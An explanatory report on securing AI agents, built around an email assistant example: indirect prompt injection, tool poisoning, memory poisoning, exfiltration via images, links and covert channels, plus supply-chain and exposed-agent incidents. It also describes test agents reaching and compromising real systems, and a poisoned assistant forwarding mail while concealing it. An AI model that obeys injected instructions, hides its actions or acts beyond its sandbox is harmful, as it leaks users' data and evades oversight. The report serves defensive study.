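# Logging, permissions and cross-prompt injection in AI systems

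## What is there to secure in an AI system?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI application is software built around a model to do a job, such as answering questions about a company's documents or handling its mail. It needs the same protection as other business software because it handles private data and acts through accounts with real powers. It also has a problem of its own, which is that text written by an outsider can work as a command even though the application only had to read it. Microsoft calls this a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA, and most other people in the field call it indirect prompt injection. Permissions (the rules on what a program may do) and logs (the records of what it did) are much older than language models, but both matter much more when an incoming message can steer the software that opens it.

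### How the application works

Applications that can act as well as answer are usually called agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so its output causes things to happen. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The same kind of loop could run an office email assistant with three tools, one to read an employee's inbox, one to search the company's files and one to send mail. For example, an employee called Priya might ask it to check whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date and, if so, to send the supplier the warehouse address.

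1. The software around the model puts together the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. It starts with the developer's instructions (what the assistant is for, how it should behave) and a description of each tool.
2. The software adds Priya's request and sends the whole context to the model.
3. The model produces output. This is either a message for Priya or a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. Here it is a call to read the inbox.
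4. The software runs the call. It connects to the mail server with whatever credentials it has and fetches the emails.
5. The software appends the tool result, in this case the text of the emails, to the context and queries the model again.
6. The model now produces a call to search the files for the address, and after that result comes back, a call to send the mail. The loop ends when the output is a plain message to Priya.

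The model produces only text and never contacts the mail server itself. At step 4, ordinary code turns some of that text into actions, so that step is the natural place to check permissions and write a log entry.

The context also accumulates. With each new request, Codex resends the earlier messages and tool calls in the conversation to the model. When the conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. If the email assistant works the same way, an email it opened at nine o'clock may still be in the context at ten, when Priya asks about something else.

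Codex labels each item in its initial prompt with a role. From highest to lowest, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant. Bolin describes the role as a sign of how much weight the content should have, which is weaker than an enforced restriction. Codex also has a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a program can reach, but it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, have to enforce their own limits.

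### Where an outsider can write

Only Priya and the developer are supposed to give the assistant instructions, but they write little of what the model receives.

| Part of the context | Who normally writes it | How an outsider's text gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The firm that built the assistant | Only through tampering with the software |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes the tool | A third party's tool brings its own description |
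| User's request | Priya | Text or links that she pastes from elsewhere |
| Inbox results | Anyone who has her address | Every incoming email |
| File search results | Colleagues, mostly | Shared documents, or a supplier's file that a colleague saved |
| Earlier steps | All of the above | Whatever came in before and is still there |

Email is the obvious way for an attacker to get instructions into an AI system. Microsoft (2025), in an account of its own defences, adds shared documents, web pages and the results of tool calls. A plain text file is enough to carry the instructions, and they can be hidden from the user, for instance as white text on a white background. As models start to accept images, audio and video, attackers can put instructions in those too.

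Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. Each tool from an MCP server comes with a description that tells the model what the tool does, and Microsoft (2025) warns in a post on MCP that an attacker can put instructions there. This variant is called tool poisoning.

An attacker's text can reach the model even through the user's own request. Microsoft (2026) describes a scenario in which a finance analyst clicks a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool to summarise the article. An attacker has added text to the link after the "#" sign. Browsers don't send that part of a web address to the site, but the summariser copies the full address into the model's context. The summary comes out slanted, although the analyst did nothing unsafe.

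Two of the email assistant's three tools bring in text that strangers may have written, and the third can send text out of the company.

### The older vocabulary

Most of the terms used to describe the security of AI systems are decades older than applications built on language models. In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into three kinds: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and preventing rightful users from using it. Security engineers now call the corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. If the assistant mails a contract to a stranger, confidentiality is lost. Moving private data to someone who is not entitled to it is called exfiltration. If the assistant wrongly alters a delivery date in a shared file, integrity is lost. If someone floods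 the assistant with junk tasks all morning and Priya can't use it, availability is lost.

Authentication and authorization are different. In Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, to authenticate is to verify the identity of whoever makes a request, and to authorize is to grant a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the access and is therefore the one to hold accountable. A permission is a particular form of access, such as permission to read a file but not to change it. Priya authenticates by typing her password, but she may open the payroll folder only if she is authorized to.

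An attacker who writes to Priya's assistant goes through neither check. He never logs in. The assistant does, perhaps as Priya, and the mail server then receives a valid credential and a request that is within her rights, so it has no ground to refuse. (A program that someone tricks into using its own authority in this way is a confused deputy.)

The principle of least privilege is the classical answer to programs that might misbehave, whatever the reason. Every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An assistant that only summarises mail does not need a tool that sends it. Least privilege limits the damage, and Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

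The investigators examine the audit log, a protected record of who did what, when, and under what authority. The log has to be protected from the attackers whose actions it records. In 1975 some people already suggested that a system could reliably record break-ins instead of preventing them all. Saltzer and Schroeder replied that designers rarely relied on this, because a clever attacker who gets in can also erase the traces.

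The last term is the trust boundary. MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through a program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. Code that checks the data lets it cross safely. A program violates the boundary when it mixes the two kinds of data in one data structure, because programmers then lose track of which pieces have been checked. An AI assistant's context similarly holds the developer's instructions and a stranger's email in one sequence. Programmers can fix this mistake in ordinary software, but in an AI application the mixing is almost part of the design, since the model has to receive the request and the email together to answer a question about the email.

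This also makes it harder to follow another of the 1975 principles, that a system should check every access for authority, which requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The model issues the request to send mail, and the tool call itself doesn't show whether that request originated in Priya's sentence or in the supplier's email.

### What cross-prompt injection is, and what people call it

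In a cross-prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in content that an AI system will read, such as an email, document or web page, and those instructions change what the system does. The attacker does not need access to the system itself.

Users can also attack the model directly by typing something meant to get round the system's rules. Microsoft, in a post on its security product Defender, calls this a user prompt injection attack (UPIA). In an XPIA, the user is the victim. If the assistant has exactly Priya's access and she tricks it into opening a file, she gets only what she could have opened herself. A stranger who does the same through an email gains the use of Priya's access. Direct attacks therefore become serious for company data mainly when the agent has more access than the user does.

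Users put an email into a model's context because they want it to affect the answer, so the influence of outside text is not always a security problem. Microsoft therefore treats an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as exfiltration or an action the user did not intend. That seems sensible for a company that has to triage bug reports, though it makes the slanted news summary above a borderline case.

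The names for this attack are inconsistent, partly because Microsoft uses several. It expands XPIA as "cross-prompt injection attack" in its Defender post and in its security documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, but as "cross-domain prompt injection" in its post on MCP. In an announcement about its Azure cloud service, Microsoft used "indirect attacks" and gave "cross-domain prompt injection attacks" as another name. All of these terms mean indirect prompt injection and are interchangeable.

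### How Microsoft sorted the failures of agents

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail. The team drew on its own tests, reviews by other groups inside the company, and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy classifies each failure as a security or safety failure, and as novel or existing. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures harm users or society at large, for instance when a system gives some users worse service than others. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing failures had already appeared in other AI systems but are more likely or more damaging in agents.

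Six of the 27 entries in the resulting grid are novel security failures, mostly in systems where several agents work together. For example, a malicious agent may pose as a legitimate one. XPIA and incorrect permissions are classed as existing security failures, meaning that they are not new but agents make them worse.

Cross-prompt injection (XPIA) is more serious in agents because they act autonomously. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instruction gives a bad answer, whereas an agent may carry the instruction out. Microsoft's team called XPIA potentially the most significant failure for agents, because it can affect any system that takes in outside data and can lead to other failures. Permissions are also a greater concern because people expect agents to do many things and so give them wide access. Where several agents pass work along, their permissions can combine in unplanned ways.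 The taxonomy's example is an agent that reads confidential personnel data and gives staff a list of tasks based on it. The staff are allowed to see the tasks but not the data, yet someone could word a request so that the agent returns both.

The taxonomy includes logging as a remedy. The team advised developers to give each agent its own identifier, so that they can assign its permissions separately and trace which component did what. It also advised them to design logs that allow timely detection of the listed failures. The taxonomy counts missing logs as a failure too, but puts them on the safety side of the grid, under transparency and accountability. In its example, employees sue their firm over an agent's decisions about their annual rewards, and the firm cannot explain the decisions because the agent kept no record of them. Listing missing logs under safety is a little odd, since they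 hurt a security investigation just as much.

The taxonomy came with an experiment on a real email assistant similar to Priya's. The testers built it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and gave it a memory, a store of text that it could write to and consult later. In one email, they told it to remember to forward messages about internal code to an outside address. Planting text in an agent's memory to affect its later work is called memory poisoning. The testers then sent thirty ordinary emails, ten of which were about internal code and needed a reply. The assistant forwarded four of those ten. It had not consulted its memory for the other six, and when the testers changed the developer's instructions to encourage it to check its memory, the forwarding rate rose above 80%. It still handled unrelated mail correctly, so Priya would have had little reason to suspect anything.

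The experiment used ten emails and one assistant, which had no checks on what it stored and ran on a model that is now old, so it can't establish a general success rate. It is better evidence of how the parts of a system interact. The change that doubled the attack's success was a reasonable product improvement that a developer might routinely make.

The first version of the taxonomy was largely a forecast. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised it after a year of attacks on deployed agents and added seven categories. These include the supply of third-party tools and plugins, text planted early in a session that biases later steps, and images that mislead agents which operate a screen. XPIA remained in the taxonomy and was the red team's most reliable way to get into a system. But the team most consistently exploited the human approval step,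 for example by sending users so many requests that they stopped reading them. Microsoft reports these findings in terms such as "high frequency", without counts, so they reflect the judgement of experienced attackers and can't be compared with a measured rate.

### How injection, permissions and logs connect

Suppose a stranger's email to Priya contains an instruction to find the current price list and send it to an outside address. The injection supplies the attacker's instruction but no ability to carry it out.

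Permissions limit what the instruction can do. If the assistant can access every company file and email anyone, it can complete the theft in two tool calls. If it can search only the folder for the delivery, or send only to addresses that Priya has approved, the same email achieves much less, even though the model still follows it. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to design for some attacks succeeding, and to give agents few privileges, grant them only when needed, and remove them after each use.

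Logs show what the instruction did. Tracing this is difficult because the stolen price list leaves in a normal email from Priya's account. Microsoft points out that messages an agent sends this way pass the standard checks for forged senders, since they really do come from the user's account. From the sent-mail folder, Priya would appear to have sent the email herself. To clear her, an investigator needs a record that connects the email to the tool call that sent it, and the tool call to the stranger's email that was in the context at the time. Microsoft warns that without proper logging, attempts to access sensitive information can go unnoticed.

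## Which ordinary security flaws turn up in AI deployments?

Someone could steal the price list from Priya's company without injecting a prompt, because the email assistant is also ordinary software, with passwords, libraries downloaded from the internet and connections to other programs. Any of these can fail in ways security engineers knew about long before language models, and the model may play no part in the failure.

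*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI Red Team ran between 2021 and October 2024. They covered over 100 products, including both bare models and complete applications. One of the paper's eight lessons is that language models amplify existing security risks as well as introducing new ones. The team thinks that discussions of AI security often overlook the existing risks, such as outdated components, passwords left in source code and missing checks on input. The paper is good evidence that these flaws occur in AI products, but it doesn't count how many of the security findings came from them.

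### An old video component

One of the team's case studies is an AI application for processing videos that relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to read and convert video. This version had a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw.

The testers uploaded an m3u8 file, a playlist that lists the addresses where the pieces of a video are stored. The program that opens the file fetches each piece. If an attacker lists an address inside the company's network, the server may fetch that too. A firewall stops the attacker from reaching the address directly, but the server is already behind the firewall, and internal services tend to trust it. In the test, the application's reply then revealed details of internal resources. The server had become a confused deputy, like Priya's assistant when it follows instructions in a stranger's email, but this attack didn't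 require manipulating a model.

The product's developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation also helps against future flaws, since an attacker can't use the video converter to send forged requests if it can't reach the network.

A video-sharing site with the same outdated version of FFmpeg would have had the same flaw, so the AI model made very little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a case in which the AI product mattered more. Researchers could reconstruct encrypted answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot by observing the lengths of the small pieces in which the answers were sent. Encryption did not hide these lengths, so fixing the flaw required a safer way of sending the answers.

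### Compromised dependencies

The video application's developers had updated too late, but in March 2026 the people harmed had installed the newest version of a package as soon as it appeared.

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets an application call models from many providers through one interface. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tentatively traces the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build process. Stolen credentials let the attackers upload directly to PyPI and bypass the project's normal release steps, so the public source code stayed clean. The malicious versions searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's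 own.

LiteLLM's maintainers say this lasted about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with the first user report after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and because Integrity360, a security company, dates the discovery to 69 minutes after the first upload. The malware was discovered partly by luck, when a bug made it start endless copies of itself and crashed a machine at FutureSearch, the company that then raised the alarm.

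The malicious versions of LiteLLM had more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimated from the package's usual traffic that 40–50% of all installs took whatever version was latest. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because security scanners also download new packages to examine them.

A lock file would have stopped most of this. It records the exact version of every package an application uses, along with a checksum (a short fingerprint of the file), so a new release can't be installed unnoticed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of its gateway software, pinned its dependencies in a similar way and was not affected. PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that blocks any release less than, say, three days old. This attack lasted far less than three days, but a cooldown on its own would also delay urgent fixes and recreate the FFmpeg problem. PyPI therefore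 advises developers to pair it with a scanner that lets security updates through.

AI mattered in this case because of where the compromised package was used, not because a model followed a bad instruction. Trend Micro points out that LiteLLM sits between developers and nearly every major model service, and an application needs a key for each service it calls. Agent frameworks and MCP servers also install LiteLLM as a dependency, so Priya's employer could have lost its passwords without anyone there having heard of the library.

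### Exposed services and leaked credentials

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, does much the same job as Priya's, but it runs on the user's own computer and can execute commands there. It became very popular in the last week of January 2026. The user controls it through a web page that by default accepts connections only from the same computer, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many people put the page on the open internet instead. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier.

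Later counts of exposed OpenClaw agents were larger. The security rating firm SecurityScorecard counted more than 135,000 in February, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026). By 31 March the count was 63,070, according to *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026), which used Censys data. These figures come from different firms, so the rise and fall may partly reflect how each firm counted. An exposed instance is also not necessarily open to anyone, since Censys found that most of the pages it could reach still required an access token, a secret string that works like a password.

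MITRE (2026) describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control pages in January. He could read the credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file. He could also type requests into the chat window to make the agent use its skills for him, and he eventually gained full administrative control of the container the agent ran in.

Either the default setting or a proper login would have kept the intruder out. Keeping the credentials outside the configuration file and applying least privilege to each one would have reduced what he could take. The agent made the exposure worse by gathering the keys to someone's mail, calendar and other services in one place and by giving the intruder a tool that would carry out plain-English requests.

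A separate flaw threatened even the people who had kept OpenClaw off the internet. It has the number CVE-2026-25253 in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, and the advisory reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes the attack:

1. The victim clicks a link that the attacker has prepared. The link opens OpenClaw's control page and includes the address of a gateway, the part of OpenClaw to which the page connects.
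2. The page connects to that address without checking it and sends along the stored access token. The address belongs to the attacker.
3. The attacker uses the token to connect to the victim's real gateway, loosens the restrictions on the agent and runs commands on the computer.

Restricting OpenClaw to local connections didn't help, because the victim's own browser made the connection. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that versions before 2026.1.29 connected and sent the token without prompting the user. OpenClaw's developers released the fixed version on 30 January. A few days later, in an assessment published by GCVE (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the possible technical impact as total but listed only a proof of concept, meaning it had no record of real attacks at that point.

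The page did not validate its input. It should have checked the address against a list of approved ones, or at least asked the user before connecting. A stolen token is serious in any web application, but this one also gave access to the settings that restricted the agent. MITRE notes that an attacker could turn off the step in which the user confirms an action. A sandbox also offers much less protection if the same token can disable it.

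### Flaws in tool connectors

Agents usually reach their tools through connectors, many of which are MCP servers, small programs that translate a model's tool calls into real operations. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues) counts 95 CVEs in MCP servers in 2025. More than 60% were injection flaws in the older sense, in which a program runs outside text as code or as a system command.

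The figure of 95 MCP-related CVEs for 2025 is uncertain. TrendAI's researchers selected AI-related CVEs with a keyword filter and a language model, and their MCP total for 2018–2025 is 102. That leaves seven from before 2025, but they also report none in earlier years, and Anthropic only released the protocol in November 2024. Some may be false matches, since "MCP" can stand for other things. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) kept only 24 of 119 CVE records after filtering, in a snapshot from February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) kept 35 of 116, though it was limited to flaws in open-source servers.

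The number of published flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 live MCP servers and got 68 vulnerabilities officially registered. Surveys of source code produce much more alarming figures, which need more careful interpretation. Endor Labs found that 82% of 2,614 MCP implementations used file operations prone to path traversal, a flaw that lets someone request files outside the permitted folder. Such an operation is a flaw only if the programmer forgot to block those requests. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined over 19,000 repositories and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities flagged by an AI tool were exploitable.

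LangFlow, a program for building AI applications, had a command injection flaw. An application starts an MCP server on its own machine by running a command, and LangFlow let users enter that command themselves. According to OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, an attacker could get a login token from a publicly accessible address, register a new "MCP server" and enter any command, which LangFlow then ran with its own privileges. This account comes from OX Security, which reported the flaw and rated it critical, not from LangFlow's developers. A flaw in mcp-remote, a widely downloaded connector package, allowed the same kind of damage. VentureBeat reports a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 for that flaw, CVE-2025-6514.

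Either a real login or an allowlist, a short list of commands that the program may run, would have stopped the LangFlow attack. The attacker typed the command himself, so the flaw again did not depend on the model.

It would make a difference in Priya's assistant. Suppose the file search tool builds a system command out of the search phrase. The phrase comes from the assistant's own model, so a programmer might see no need to check it. But the model may have just read a stranger's email, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted input can produce any output at all. A carefully worded email could then reach the flaw through the model, even though the attacker has no access to the search tool. The tool has to treat the model's phrase as it would treat one typed by a stranger. (Malicious tool descriptions are a different problem, because they work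 on the model and need no bug in the connector.)

### Faulty isolation

Isolation was half of the remedy for the outdated FFmpeg, but someone has to check that it is in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes what happened when nobody had checked. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability with exercises in which a model must break into a fictional machine and find a hidden piece of text. The exercises were supposed to run without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied some of the test environments, left the machines connected without either company knowing.

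Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. The worst incident exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a malicious package was available on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that lost credentials as a result. In the third, a model compromised a company's internet-facing application. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic discovered them only in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the incidents.

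The standard control is a firewall that blocks all outgoing connections except those on a list, together with a test before each exercise to confirm that the internet can't be reached. Anthropic says that checking all the internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The models' instructions said there was no internet access, but instructions in a prompt can't block a connection. The organisations the models connected to also had ordinary weaknesses, including weak passwords and services that required no login.

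Conventional test software contacts only the addresses its programmers gave it, so it might have left an unintended connection unused for years. These agents chose their own next steps, and their task was to find a way into other machines. Anthropic had considered a test environment with only fictional contents low-risk, but now says that a capable agent can be a substantial threat even with no sensitive data nearby. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in blaming a configuration error rather than its model's behaviour, so the outside review it was discussing with the evaluation organisation METR matters. The open connection itself is hardly in doubt, because the agents could not have reached any of the three organisations without it.

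## How does cross-prompt injection take control of a system?

FFmpeg needed an update, and OpenClaw's control page needed a confirmation step before connecting. When an email takes control of Priya's assistant, there may be no such bug to fix. The price list can leave the company even if the mail and file servers check every credential correctly and the assistant's software runs exactly as its programmers intended.

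*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of how cross-prompt injection takes control of a system. Security researchers already knew about prompt injection, but they mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application fetches web pages or emails for its model, a stranger can write part of what the model receives. They built test applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, sending email and storing notes, and used planted text to steer all of them, as well as Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. These were demonstrations, many with mock tools and prepared content, so they don't show how often such attacks work. But the paper's explanation, that fetching outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, has held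 up well.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words converted into numbers. The developer's instructions, Priya's request and the supplier's email all become tokens in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to predict the next token. The surrounding software uses special tokens for roles such as "user" and "tool" to mark where each part starts, but these markers are also tokens in the sequence. Training makes the model more likely to obey text under one marker than text under another, but nothing enforces the difference. *ASIDE* (2025) points out that in ordinary models, a word enters the model with the same numerical representation whether it belongs to an instruction or to data.

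A model can act on requests in the text it is processing even when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. They told it to summarise some emails and never to act on requests inside them. One email, a friendly note about a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it.

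They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Take a task s, some data d, and an extra request x. Put x among the data and record the model's output, then put x among the instructions and record the output again. The separation score is the average difference D between the two:

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here g is the model, which takes the instructions as its first input and the data as its second. If a model only joins its two inputs, it receives s + x + d both times, so its score is zero. A model that never executes anything in the data should score high.

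In practice, the test used requests whose answer would show up as a specific word in the output. For example, the task is to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and the text ends with a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the question when it should only have judged the tone. Across a dataset of 9,160 such cases, none of the tested models separated instructions from data well. Careful prompting and further training either did little or made the models less useful. All of these models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

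Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a piece of text. The training texts were identical apart from their role markers, so the classifiers could only learn the effect of the markers. The researchers then labelled a whole conversation about gardening as user text. For passages in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifiers still gave an average probability of 85% to the reasoning role and only 2% to the user role. The model apparently assigned roles based on the style of the text, and the label had little effect.

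This kind of confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, and text that sounds like a user might also work better for other reasons. A separate test on harmful chat requests comes closer to showing a cause. Ye and colleagues reworded the attack text to keep its argument but drop the imitated style, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

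### Why one email can affect every later action

The loop from the start of the report can be written as a formula. At step t the model A takes the context and produces an action a_t, which is either a tool call or a message to the user:

a_t = A(context_t)

The software carries out the action and gets back an observation o_t, such as the text of some emails. It then adds both to the context:

context_(t+1) = context_t + a_t + o_t

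Suppose the attacker wrote part of o_1, the first tool result. The software only adds to the context, so his text is in context_2 and every later context, which makes it part of the input to every later action. He also has indirect influence through later tool results, because o_2 depends on a_2. For example, if his email affects which file the assistant looks up, that file enters the context too.

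Controlling part of the input is weaker than controlling the output, and the model may ignore the injected text. But text that fails at one step may still work at a later one. In the Bing Chat tests, Greshake and colleagues found that the model could keep pursuing an injected goal throughout the conversation. When the user didn't reveal his name at the first attempt, the chatbot asked for it again later. Shortening a long conversation doesn't reliably remove the injection's influence, because if a model writes the summary, it works from a context that includes the attacker's text.

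### From a supplier's email to a leaked file

Suppose an attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox and emails Priya from it. The visible part of the email confirms a delivery date. Instructions hidden in white text on a white background cause a susceptible model to look up the current price list and send it to an outside address.

| Step | Who or what acts | What happens | Authority used |
|---|---|---|---|
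| 1 | Attacker | Sends the email | The supplier's stolen login, which carries no rights at Priya's company |
| 2 | Company mail server | Puts the email in Priya's inbox | The ordinary rule that outsiders may write to staff |
| 3 | Priya | Asks whether the supplier has confirmed the date | Her own |
| 4 | Model | Outputs a call to read the inbox | None, since it only produces text |
| 5 | Assistant's software | Fetches the email and adds its text to the context | Priya's access to her mail |
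| 6 | Model | Outputs a call to search for the price list | None |
| 7 | Assistant's software | Runs the search and adds the price list to the context | Priya's access to company files |
| 8 | Model | Outputs a call to mail the price list to the outside address | None |
| 9 | Assistant's software and mail server | Send the mail | Priya's right to send mail |
| 10 | Model | Outputs a message telling Priya that the date is confirmed | None |

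The assistant does what Priya asked until step 6, when the attack takes effect and the software starts carrying out valid requests that she never made. The attacker has no access of his own to the company's files and uses Priya's throughout. The final message answers her question correctly, so she has no reason to look further.

The attack could still go wrong if the model doesn't follow the hidden text, the search returns the wrong file, or Priya spots the message in her sent mail. But the attacker doesn't have to plan every step. In one of their Bing Chat tests, Greshake and colleagues injected only the goal of getting the user's real name without arousing suspicion. The model came up with its own small talk, including questions about the user's work as a journalist.

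Microsoft's red team reports that many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning details about an agent, such as the names of its tools or the rules for when it asks for approval. The team could often get these details by asking the agent directly.

### Ways in

Email is convenient for the attacker because he can choose his victim and deliver the text himself. If he uses a web page, he has to wait for someone's assistant to fetch it, although he can try to push the page up the search rankings. Greshake and colleagues put instructions in comments in a page's source code, which browsers don't display, and Bing Chat followed them when a user opened the page with the chat sidebar switched on. If the attacker uses a shared document, he also has to wait for someone to read it, but by then it may no longer appear to come from him. If a colleague of Priya's saves a supplier's brochure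 to the company drive, a search months later returns it as a company file.

Any other tool result can carry instructions too. A short injection can make the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so someone inspecting the first email would find very little. Some routes work better than others. Greshake and colleagues planted text in a software package to influence GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and found that the text was much less effective inside larger programs.

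Injection through images matters most for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. According to Microsoft, attackers can use text too small for a person to read, buttons placed outside the visible area, or pictures with instructions in them. A user could look at the same page as the agent and see nothing odd.

Tool descriptions work a little differently from the other routes. An email enters the context at some step, after the model has called the tool that fetches it. The description of a connected tool is usually there from the beginning, so it can influence even the first action, and it does so for everybody who uses the agent. Microsoft's incident response team sets out how such an attack could go in a finance department:

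1. The department has an agent that handles invoices. It uses an outside MCP server to check suppliers' bank details, which the team's service owner approved without a separate security review.
2. Someone updates the server. The tool keeps its name and the summary that users see, but its full description now also directs the agent to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each check.
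3. The agent picks up the new description automatically, because nobody configured it to require fresh approval after a change.
4. An analyst asks an ordinary question about a supplier. The agent gathers the invoices and sends them along with the check.
5. The server returns a believable answer and passes the invoice summary to the attacker.

The analyst had the right to read the invoices, and the company had approved the server, so no single action broke a rule. Microsoft presents this as a pattern and names no victim, but it says attackers have been observed using such techniques against company agents in 2026. A malicious server can also interfere with tools that aren't its own, because its description sits in the same context as theirs and can contain instructions to the model for using them.

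### Ways out

An attacker who injects an instruction can steal data only if the system also has a way to send the data out. In the trace above, the assistant's mail tool sent it. Removing that tool would close only one channel, and Microsoft's account of its defences lists several others.

An image may be the easiest leak to overlook. Many assistants display their answers in a web browser and can include pictures. The injected text makes the model include a picture whose address is on the attacker's server and contains the stolen data. The browser sends that data to the server when it requests the picture, so Priya doesn't have to click on anything. Even if her assistant could only read and summarise, with no tool for sending anything, it could leak the price list this way unless its developers had blocked outside images.

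A link works much the same way, except that the user has to click on it. The model can give it harmless-looking text, such as the title of a document. Tools that aren't meant for sending messages can also leak data. An agent that can write to a public code repository can publish a secret there, and a search tool can leak one if the search terms end up somewhere the attacker can see them.

An attacker can also steal data through a covert channel, in which the data never appears in any message. Suppose a tool has an effect the attacker can observe, such as marking a meeting request as read. The agent can then reveal one bit by either using the tool or not using it. A six-digit code takes about twenty such bits. This method would be slow for a price list but practical for something as short as a password.

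Theft is only one use for the attack. An assistant that can send mail could send Priya's colleagues a link to a fake login page from her real account. If the agent can run commands on her computer, the attacker's commands may run with all of her rights. In test applications built by Greshake and colleagues, an injected email made an assistant read the user's address book and forward the email to the contacts, so that it could infect their assistants too. In another test, the model collected new instructions from the attacker's server, which let the attacker change its task. They also made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly, which an attacker can do without any tools.

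### How an injection outlasts the conversation

When Priya closes a conversation, the assistant discards its context, which should remove the injected text. But many assistants also have a memory, and they load some of it into the context at the start of the next conversation. If the attacker's text reaches the memory, it can return in later conversations without the attacker sending another email.

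Greshake and colleagues had already tried this in 2023. Their GPT-4 application could save notes, and an injection caused it to save part of the attack. They then reset the application, which behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. At that point it read its own note and fell under the injection again. (The payload was harmless. It made the model talk like a pirate.)

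*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, describes the more realistic test, a Microsoft experiment on a GPT-4o email assistant. A planted memory led the assistant to forward mail about internal code to an outsider. The assistant kept separate stores for procedures, past events and facts, and chose what to save in them. The poisoned email arrived before all the others. It looked like a routine question about documentation but asked the assistant to follow a new procedure from then on. The assistant saved the procedure as a fact. When a later email about code came in, a memory search retrieved the entry, and the assistant acted on it. No person had to approve the entry before the assistant stored or used it.

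The assistant forwarded four of the ten emails about code. This rose to more than 80% when its instructions told it to check its memory first. In the first version of the attack, the assistant often mentioned in its reply that it was forwarding the message. After the testers changed the wording, it replied normally and then forwarded the thread separately.

Given a result of four out of ten, the usual statistical formula shows that the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%, even before accounting for the age of the model. The mechanism does not depend on the exact rate, though. In later work on deployed agents, Microsoft's red team found that attackers could often combine injection with memory poisoning, and that a single successful injection was enough to affect later sessions.

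Memory can hold false facts as well as instructions. If Priya's assistant has stored the wrong bank account for a supplier, it can cause harm without following an attacker's instructions.

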